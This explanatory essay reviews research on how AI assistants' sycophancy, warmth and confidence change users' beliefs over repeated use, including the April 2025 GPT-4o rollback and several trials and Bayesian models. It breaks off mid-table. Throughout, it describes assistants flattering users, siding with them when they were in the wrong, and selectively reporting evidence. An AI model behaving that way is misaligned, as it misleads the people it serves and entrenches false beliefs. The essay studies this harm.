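# Measuring how an AI assistant's agreeableness changes users' beliefs over repeated use: dose, tolerance and carryover

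## What the trials would measure, and the terms they use

Studies of an AI assistant's agreeableness cover how readily it agrees with the user, how warm it sounds and how sure it seems. Assistants differ in all three, and companies adjust these traits from one version to the next. Many people talk to an assistant every day, and a randomised trial could measure how its agreeableness affects their beliefs. Researchers would randomly assign people to different levels of agreeableness for several weeks, then compare their beliefs at the end. Most of the terms used in such trials come from drug research.

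In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally gave many ChatGPT users a stronger dose of agreeableness. On 24 April it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

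Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of a small number of users on the new version with that of users on the old one. The company measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release check tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model even more agreeable.

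None of those measures could have revealed a change in belief. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked a reply, and people may like a reply because it agrees with them, in which case ratings improve as the problem gets worse. To detect a change in belief, OpenAI would have had to ask users what they thought about some question before they got the new version and again afterwards. It would also have needed more time, because twenty flattering replies over a month might leave a person much surer of a bad plan or merely tired of the flattery, and early ratings would not show which. OpenAI conceded part of this when it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither of its accounts reports what users came to believe during those days, so the episode provides evidence about how companies test assistants but very little about users' beliefs.

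### Sycophancy, warmth and expressed confidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming a user beyond what the evidence or the situation warrants, so agreeing with a true claim is not sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a tendency "to excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cases where the assistant confirms a false fact (that Sydney is the capital of Australia), endorses a distorted judgement (that one failed exam ruins a future) or encourages an emotion.

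Researchers broadly agree on what sycophancy is but disagree a good deal about which behaviours count. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts' averaged ratings ranked the behaviours very reliably (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's ratings were far less reliable (0.18). Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average, while behaviours that affirmed the user only indirectly, through tone, deference or softened criticism, averaged a near-neutral 0.14.

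That near-neutral score is a good reason to treat warmth separately. Warmth is a friendly, caring or personal style, whatever the assistant says about the user's views. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes a complimentary manner from a stance that moves towards the user's own.

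Expressed confidence is how sure the assistant sounds, whether or not it is right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores it from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 1, for language that leaves no room for doubt; "almost certain" ranks above "very good chance". How sure a model sounds is a poor guide to its internal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers. On classification tasks, they compared each rating with the probability the model had internally assigned to that answer. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models tuned to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, also had a wider gap between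 stated confidence and accuracy than untuned models did. An experimenter who makes an assistant sound surer is therefore changing little more than how it speaks.

To see how the traits differ, suppose a user has sold twelve homemade candles to friends and now plans to quit their job and sell candles full time.

- Sycophancy alone: "Twelve sales may well be enough to go on. Resigning seems reasonable." The tone is flat and the wording hedged, but the reply endorses a plan that the evidence does not support.
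- Warmth alone: "How lovely that your friends enjoyed them, and I can tell how much this means to you. I'm not sure friends can tell you what strangers would buy, though."
- Expressed confidence alone: "Twelve sales to friends do not show demand. Keep the job until strangers are buying."

The traits are harder to separate in real models. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, the models gave wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on plain factual questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. The tests involved no real users, but they suggest that a researcher who makes a model warmer for a trial may also make it more sycophantic and less accurate. The researcher could then attribute to warmth an effect caused by bad information.

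### Dose and time, starting with coffee

Caffeine is a familiar example. The dose is how much a person takes at once, and a cup of coffee contains roughly 100 mg. Exposure is how many doses the person takes and over what period. A dose-response curve gives the average outcome at each dose. In *Dose and timing effects of caffeine on subsequent sleep*, Gardiner, Weakley and colleagues (2024) gave 23 men capsules containing no caffeine, 100 mg or 400 mg at set times before bed. They detected no effect of 100 mg, even when the men took it four hours before bedtime, but 400 mg disturbed sleep when taken up to twelve hours before. Three doses give only a crude curve, which doesn't show where between 100 mg and 400 mg caffeine starts to disturb sleep.

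The men rated their sleep as clearly worse only when they had taken the 400 mg four hours before bed, but the recordings also showed disturbance when they had taken it earlier. People who say an assistant's flattery has no effect on them could be wrong in the same way.

Tolerance is a weaker response to the same dose after repeated exposure. In *Time course of tolerance to the performance benefits of caffeine*, Lara, Ruiz-Moreno and colleagues (2019) gave eleven active people the same dose of caffeine every day for 20 days and measured their power on an exercise bike. Caffeine helped most on the first day and progressively less after that, though some benefit lasted for more than two weeks. A person can also become tolerant to one effect but not another. *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise*, a review, notes that regular users may feel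 less stimulated by caffeine but still perform better with it. Similarly, an assistant's agreement may still change the beliefs of a user who no longer enjoys its compliments.

Accumulation is a total effect that grows as exposures add up. If caffeine has a half-life of six hours, meaning the body removes half of it in that time, a person who drinks a 100 mg cup every six hours has 150 mg in the body after the second cup and 175 mg after the third, and the amount levels off near 200 mg. The caffeine left from earlier cups causes carryover, an effect of an earlier dose that is still present when a later one is given or measured. A washout is a gap without exposure, meant to let the earlier effect disappear. Gardiner and colleagues left 48 hours between conditions. Even with a six-hour half-life, the amount halves eight times in that gap, leaving less than 2 mg of a 400 mg dose.

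Stopping can have its own effects. *The impact of daily caffeine intake on nighttime sleep* compared ten days of caffeine, ten days of placebo (a dummy capsule), and a third condition in which volunteers switched abruptly from caffeine to placebo on the ninth day. The researchers needed the third condition to separate the effect of taking caffeine from the effect of stopping.

Each of these terms has a counterpart in a trial of a chatbot.

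| Term | With a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Dose | How sycophantic, warm or confident the experimenter makes the replies |
| Exposure | The number and spacing of conversations at that setting, such as one a day for four weeks |
| Dose-response curve | The average change in belief at each setting, which may rise steadily, level off or turn down |
| Tolerance | The same degree of flattery moves a person less in week four than in week one |
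| Accumulation | The total change in belief keeps growing as conversations add up |
| Carryover | A belief that shifted under a flattering assistant is still shifted when the person moves to a blunt one, or when a researcher asks a month later |
| Washout | Some weeks without the assistant, in the hope that the earlier shift fades |

A belief can show both tolerance and accumulation. For example, a person's confidence in a plan might rise by 4 points in the first week with a flattering assistant, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The weekly increase is shrinking, which is tolerance, but the total has reached 7 points and is still rising, which is accumulation. A researcher who looked only at the weekly change would miss the accumulation and report that the effect was wearing off.

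### Where the comparison with a drug fails

Unlike people who take the same capsule, two people using a chatbot on the same setting can receive quite different doses of sycophancy. The dose depends partly on the user because, as Du and colleagues point out, sycophancy is mostly a reaction to an opinion or feeling the user has stated. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user did not. These figures are observational, so pushback may not have caused the difference. People may argue most about the topics on which the model gives way most easily.

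The dose can also change over time as the assistant's behaviour changes. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, and described the problem as "compounded over time". If a user's beliefs shift faster in the second month, the user may have become more susceptible or the assistant may have become more flattering. Researchers would need a record of the assistant's replies to tell which.

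The comparison is weakest for washout. The liver removes caffeine at a fairly predictable rate, but beliefs have no known half-life. After a month without the assistant, someone it persuaded that a colleague was to blame for a quarrel may have forgotten the conversation but still believe the conclusion. They may also have acted on that belief, for example by sending an angry message, and the month away does not undo the message or the new evidence that the colleague's reply provides.

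Flattery is harder to conceal than a drug. A capsule hides its contents, so neither the volunteer nor the researcher needs to know who got which treatment. But users read the flattery, so they may notice it and guess the purpose of the trial.

### How a trial assigns doses and reports effects

ChatGPT users can already choose something like a dose of warmth by setting it to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Comparing people who picked More with people who picked Less would be weak evidence of what warmth does, since lonelier or more trusting people might prefer the warmer setting and might already differ in their beliefs. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance choose the setting. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that researchers haven't measured, so a later difference between them is probably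 due to the setting. Random assignment doesn't give the same protection to comparisons based on how much flattery each user went on to draw out.

In a parallel-group trial, each person gets one randomly assigned dose and stays on it. This design is simple and avoids carryover between doses, but people differ so much from one another that it takes many participants to detect a modest effect. In a crossover trial, each person receives several doses in a random order, and the researcher compares people with themselves. Gardiner's trial and Lara's both used this design, which allowed them to use only 23 and 11 participants. This works only if the effects of earlier doses have worn off or the researcher can estimate what remains of them, and both conditions are hard to meet with beliefs.

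Studies measure beliefs on different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. If confidence in a plan runs from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20, and the group with the flattering assistant ends up 4 points higher, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. Gardiner and colleagues follow a convention that treats effects below 0.2 as trivial and effects of 0.8 or more as large. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD would put the average person in the flattered group at about the 58th percentile of the other group. A shift that small is hardly noticeable in one person but might be worth worrying about across hundreds of millions of users.

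A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a trial has estimated an effect. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. With 350 people in each group, the 4-point difference above would have an interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. With 50 in each group, the interval would run from about −4 to 12, so the result would be consistent with flattery having no effect or a big one. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect. The same caution applies to the trial of 23 men in which a cup of coffee looked harmless.

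### Three views of the danger

One view is that agreeable assistants distort people's beliefs and that repeated use compounds the distortion. Another is that users learn to discount flattery, and that an ordinary week with an assistant includes too little of it to change their beliefs much. A third is that the average effect may well be small, but that the effect is severe for a minority of users.

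The views differ in how they expect users' beliefs to change with dose and over time, which a trial can measure. If the harm compounds with use, stronger doses should change users more, the total change should grow from week to week, and it should persist after use ends. If users correct for flattery, the dose-response curve should be shallow, tolerance should develop early, and any remaining shift should fade. If a minority bears the risk, the average curve could be nearly flat, so a trial would need to test whether some users' individual curves are steep and whether researchers could have identified those users beforehand.

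## The case that agreeable assistants distort beliefs and that use compounds it

People who hold this view think the harm comes from a loop. An assistant takes the user's side more readily than another person would. The user enjoys the conversation, becomes surer of being right and less inclined to check, and returns with a firmer belief, which the assistant supports again. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* gives the example of someone who thinks they have found a secret pattern in stock market data and makes bolder claims as the assistant affirms each one. No single reply has to be alarming, or even false. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), University of Toronto researcher Ahmed calls this "a slow and invisible dark side of AI" because people who hear constant validation stop questioning their own decisions.

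Experiments support several of these steps. The claim that each conversation adds to the effect of the one before rests mostly on mathematical models.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared human advisers with 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and counted how often replies explicitly approved of what the person had done or planned to do. The human advisers approved 39% of the time. The models averaged 48 percentage points more, or about 87%. The paper's summary describes the gap as "49% more often", a phrase that The Decoder repeated, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. The models approved more than twice as often as people did.

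These rates leave out replies that took no explicit stand. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted, so the 87% describes a minority of its advice. Cheng and colleagues still found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On a third set, which had no human comparison, the models approved 47% of the time. It contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or faking a supervisor's signature. All the tests ran between March and August 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

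### What one conversation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, each participant imagined being the person in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read one reply. Participants did not know that the forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's answers, which defended the person. The others argued, in the same style, that the person was at fault. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

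The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
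| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The live chat is the closest to ordinary use, and it produced the smallest effects, roughly 0.6 SD for conviction and 0.25 SD for willingness to repair, judging by the width of the intervals. That is still a lot for one short conversation about something the participants had lived through. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

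Tone made no detectable difference to either rating. A chatty, affectionate reply moved people about as much as a machine-like one with the same content, which suggests that sycophancy rather than warmth caused the shift. Each person read only one reply, so this is little evidence of what a friendly manner does over weeks. People trusted a reply less when the label led them to think an AI had written it, but it shifted their judgement just as much.

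The main weakness is the comparison group. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.03-point difference is therefore between people the chatbot defended and people it condemned, and some of it may come from the condemnation. The researchers had no neutral group because, when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. This is a problem for any study that needs a zero dose of sycophancy.

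After the live chat, the sycophantic group rated the replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. They also said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points (0.33 to 0.88), or about 13%. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the experiment that varied the label, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. These results suggest how a second conversation could have a larger effect than the first, because the user returns willingly and now trusts the assistant more. But the researchers measured only whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

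Cheng and colleagues describe other ways the risk could compound. Companies train models on users' immediate satisfaction, so if users prefer flattery, the next model may flatter more. OpenAI's April 2025 update, whose training reward included thumbs-up data, looks like an example. Companies also have little reason to remove flattery that keeps people using the product. And someone who takes their quarrels to an assistant may take fewer of them to friends, who would have objected. In an article from Stanford University (2026), Cheng advises against using AI as a substitute for people in such matters.

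### Politics, with a control group

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with an unmodified GPT-4o. The control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

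*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The two chatbots therefore left people about 5 points apart in extremity, and flattery accounts for a little over half of that gap. If quarrels worked the same way, flattery would explain roughly half a point of the 1.03 that Cheng and colleagues found in the live chat. They may not, since people have often held their political views for years and may have gone over a quarrel only a few times.

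The unmodified GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme than the control conversation did, although Iyer notes that the researchers had predicted it would. This makes the main result harder to apply to ordinary use, where people mostly talk to an assistant that nobody has told to validate them. But this is one experiment on one topic, and it could easily have missed a true effect of about a point.

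The second experiment, with 1,019 people, switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and chose them more often. They considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. After talking to the sycophantic chatbots, they were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

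The third experiment, with 1,183 people, is the most useful for a trial designer because it separated validating people's views from supplying facts, which sycophantic chatbots do at the same time. All the chatbots either validated or challenged people's views, but only some supplied facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the researchers found no such difference. Validation did explain how much people enjoyed the conversation.

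People may therefore enjoy one feature of a sycophantic assistant and be persuaded by another. A user could tire of the praise after a week but keep absorbing a one-sided selection of facts. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that the sycophantic replies in their chats were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An experimenter who varied only the compliments might see almost no effect on belief and wrongly conclude that sycophancy is harmless.

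### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, offer a mathematical account of why one-sided evidence would mislead even a careful person. They model the user as a Bayesian, someone who adjusts each belief by exactly as much as the laws of probability require. The user needs no vanity and no wish to be right. The model runs as follows:

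1. The user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀).
2. The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, with those probabilities, and tells the assistant.
3. An unbiased assistant would now supply an example from the real world. The sycophantic one supplies an example, d₁, of the kind one would expect to see if h\* were true.
4. The user takes d₁ for an example from the real world and updates: p(h | d₀, d₁) is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

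With an unbiased assistant, repeated examples bring the user to the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses. With the sycophantic one, Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over users and examples, the probability of each hypothesis after the reply equals its probability before:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The assistant's examples cannot correct users' beliefs because they reflect what users already expect. Before asking, a user expects some mixture of examples, weighted by how likely each hypothesis seems. Users voice hypotheses in those same proportions and the assistant generates examples to match, so on average it produces exactly the mixture they expected.

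An individual who has named h\*, however, sees repeated examples that fit it and grows more confident in it. Suppose 100 people each give the true explanation of some pattern a 30% chance and a false one 70%. About 30 of them will name the true explanation and 70 the false one. If they stick with their first answer, then after many sycophantic replies about 30 will be nearly certain of the truth and about 70 nearly certain of the falsehood. The average belief in the truth is still 30%. A trial that compared only average beliefs would find no change even though everyone had become nearly certain, which is a strong reason to measure certainty and extremity as well.

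Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people's early guesses are narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot. The first three versions below gave only sequences that obeyed the true rule.

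| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | not given in the main comparisons |

Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 learns almost nothing but feels confirmed, whereas seeing 2-8-14 would force them to reconsider. The unmodified chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm, and its users found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random even numbers.

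The result supports the model, with some qualifications. Most of the gap in confidence between the unmodified chatbot group and the random-sequence group comes from a sharp fall in the random group. Confidence rose by only 5.4 points, or 0.24 SD, with the unmodified chatbot, so its effect was mainly to prevent doubts that people should have had. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which makes the confidence comparison less reliable. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance.

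It is also debatable whether the unmodified chatbot was being sycophantic. As Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, a model might supply a sequence that fits the user's guess because it treats the guess as a request for verification, or because it tends to continue the pattern it is given. The effect on the user's confidence would be the same, but training the model to flatter less might not fix it. Discovery was no lower with the chatbot instructed to validate people enthusiastically than with the unmodified one, which again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than the praise.

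### A worked example: the candle seller's 25 replies

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a longer conversation as a series of rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot privately looks at some pieces of evidence and mentions one, and the user updates their belief. A reader can follow one belief by hand using the paper's probabilities.

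The person who sold twelve candles to friends starts out 50% confident that strangers would buy them too. In this example, strangers would not. Each day brings two new pieces of evidence, such as an online enquiry or a slow morning at a market stall. Each piece is encouraging with probability 3/5 if strangers would buy and 2/5 if they would not. Every day the seller says they feel hopeful, and the assistant mentions one of the two pieces. It never lies, but it chooses an encouraging piece whenever there is one.

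A seller who takes the replies at face value assumes the assistant picks which news to report at random. Encouraging news would then be 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if strangers would buy as if they wouldn't. The seller therefore multiplies the odds that strangers would buy by 1.5 after each encouraging reply, and by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, after each discouraging one.

A seller who allows for the bias considers how likely this assistant is to give each reply. It gives a discouraging reply only when both pieces of evidence are discouraging, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if strangers would buy and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if they would not. An encouraging reply therefore multiplies the odds that strangers would buy by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.31, and a discouraging one multiplies them by 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44. Allowing for the bias makes encouragement slightly weaker evidence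 than it seems and discouragement much stronger evidence.

| Reply | Belief at face value | Belief allowing for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1. Encouraging | 60% | 57% |
| 2. Encouraging | 69% | 63% |
| 3. Discouraging | 60% | 43% |
| 4. Encouraging | 69% | 50% |
| 5. Discouraging | 60% | 31% |

The two sellers' beliefs move further apart as they read more replies. In 25 replies, this assistant gives on average 16 encouraging ones and 9 discouraging ones. With exactly that mix, the trusting seller reaches 94% confidence that strangers will buy and the wary seller falls to 5%, even though both read the same replies and every reply was true. If the assistant had picked its evidence at random, the trusting seller would typically have seen 10 encouraging replies and 15 discouraging ones, and ended at about 12%.

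An assistant that invents good news whenever it has none would give only encouraging replies. The trusting seller's confidence would pass 99% at the twelfth reply, while the wary seller's would stay at 50% indefinitely, because encouragement that comes whether or not there is good news carries no information.

### When the user does not know how biased the assistant is

The wary seller knew exactly how the assistant chooses what to say, which real users don't. Chandra and colleagues simulated what happens without that knowledge. They set the chance that a reply is sycophantic at values from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. The simulated user voices opinions in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70% confident in one side voices it 70% of the time and gets support for it, so a small early lean can grow. The researchers counted a conversation as a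 catastrophic spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false claim.

Spirals hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. For a user who did not suspect sycophancy, the rate was significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it rose to one half when all of them were. At that point the replies contain no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of whichever side they voiced first. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so responding to the user's opinion did harm beyond that caused by the falsehoods.

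Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them, for the reason the candle example shows. The other remedy was a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, starts with no idea how much, and estimates it from the replies. This user spiralled far less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate declined from 60% upwards. Users can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with everything, but one that agrees half the time still seems worth listening to. The truthful sycophant did more damage to this informed user than the one that invented things, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

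The simulation predicts that more sycophancy always does more harm to trusting users, while the harm to suspicious users rises with sycophancy and then falls. A trial that compared a neutral assistant only with an extremely sycophantic one could therefore miss the dose that harms suspicious users most.

A little evidence from real cases suggests that suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy is not enough to protect a user from its effects. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who, within weeks of using a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chat transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling into delusion. One case cannot show how often this happens.

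I would be more cautious about another of their conclusions.

The ideal Bayesian in the simulation is meant to be an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. But this simulated user treats every reply as new evidence, and many people don't. Someone who dismisses most of what a chatbot tells them is less rational by the model's standard, but also less likely to be misled by its sycophancy.

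### From one conversation to many

Critics of this view point out that participants in these experiments used an assistant only briefly. Cheng and colleagues' participants read one reply or chatted for eight turns, Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations, and the number puzzle took the median participant 5.4 minutes. All three teams measured beliefs in the same session. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of sycophancy is an exception. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report contrary results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

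The models cover many rounds, but they assume the compounding that a long trial would have to observe. Their simulated users treat the fiftieth agreeable reply as new evidence, as informative as the first. They never get bored, forget a conversation or notice that the assistant is repeating itself. They also never hear from anyone else, such as a spouse who can see the candle seller's bank balance. In real users, any of these could slow or stop the compounding.

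One sycophantic conversation added 2.68 points to people's political extremity. If each of twenty conversations added that much, the total would be about 54 points, enough to turn a moderate into an extremist. If each added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 5.4 points, however many conversations the person had. The result of a single-conversation experiment is equally consistent with both patterns.

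## The case that users correct for flattery and that ordinary exposure is weak

Critics of the compounding view think people give little weight to what an agreeable assistant says, much as shoppers discount compliments from clothes shop staff because they know the staff compliment everyone. They add that most conversations with an assistant don't touch on the beliefs that anyone worries about, so a month of ordinary use includes too little agreement on any one subject to change a person's beliefs much.

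The best evidence for this is two large experiments from late 2026, though neither quite tests flattery over time. One was on short chats about decisions, and the other was on eight weeks of covert political persuasion.

### Sycophantic advice that brought choices together

In the October 2026 version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann report an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. Each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax somebody owes. The researchers took almost the whole set from an earlier study, so they are unlikely to have picked tasks to suit a conclusion.

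For each decision, participants read the problem and said which way they were leaning, for instance towards giving the stranger little or a substantial amount. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with a more sycophantic one. Each participant experienced all three conditions, on different tasks. The chats lasted up to four minutes and began with a prewritten message stating the participant's leaning. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 with the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

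The main outcome was "divergence", the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chat, people who leaned towards generosity give $2.00 on average and people who leaned against it give $0.80, a divergence of $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.95, the divergence has shrunk to $0.95, and choices have converged. An assistant that strengthened people's leanings would widen the gap.

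To combine the 30 tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann divided each choice by its standard deviation in the no-chat group and fitted this equation:

choice = α + β₀ × Up + β₁ × (Chat × Up) + β₂ × (Chat × Down) + error

Up is 1 for people who leaned towards the higher option and 0 for the rest, Down is the reverse, and Chat is 1 for people who talked to the assistant. So β₁ is the shift a chat causes in people who leaned up, and β₂ is the shift it causes in people who leaned down. The change in divergence is β₁ − β₂.

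| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it favoured the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of its arguments that favoured the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Shift in people who leaned up (β₁) | −0.113 SD | −0.012 SD |
| Shift in people who leaned down (β₂) | +0.103 SD | +0.021 SD |
| Change in divergence (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 SD | −0.033 SD |

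The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together, about a fifth of the 1.03 SD gap that existed without a chat. More than a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning, which may have been enough to tell people something they had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 SD smaller after a chat. The more sycophantic assistant produced significantly less convergence, so sycophancy did affect participants. But even that dose only cancelled the convergence, leaving people no further apart than they were without a chat.

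Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy just before they made their predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

To check whether their assistant was unusually mild, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the stronger version. Sycophancy had shown no upward trend since 2024.

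Some of the 0.22 SD may be an artefact. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone at one end of a scale can move only towards the other, so even random changes of mind look like convergence. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of how certain people were, the figure fell to about 0.14 SD, which is still well above zero.

### How discounting would work

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a small mathematical model of why sycophantic advice need not push people apart. The assistant has an honest but imperfect estimate, s, of the best choice. It shifts that estimate by an amount β in the direction the user leans, which d records as +1 or −1. The user expects a shift of β̄, subtracts it, and averages what remains with their own view, giving the assistant's estimate a weight w between 0 and 1:

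message = s + β × d

choice = (1 − w) × own view + w × (message − β̄ × d)

Two investors have $1,000 each. The bold one wants to put $700 into a stock fund and the cautious one $300, so they start $400 apart. The assistant's honest estimate is $500, and both investors give it a weight of one half. The bold investor's figure comes first in each cell below.

| Actual and expected slant | Assistant's advice | After subtracting the expected slant | Final choices | Gap |
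|---|---|---|---|---|
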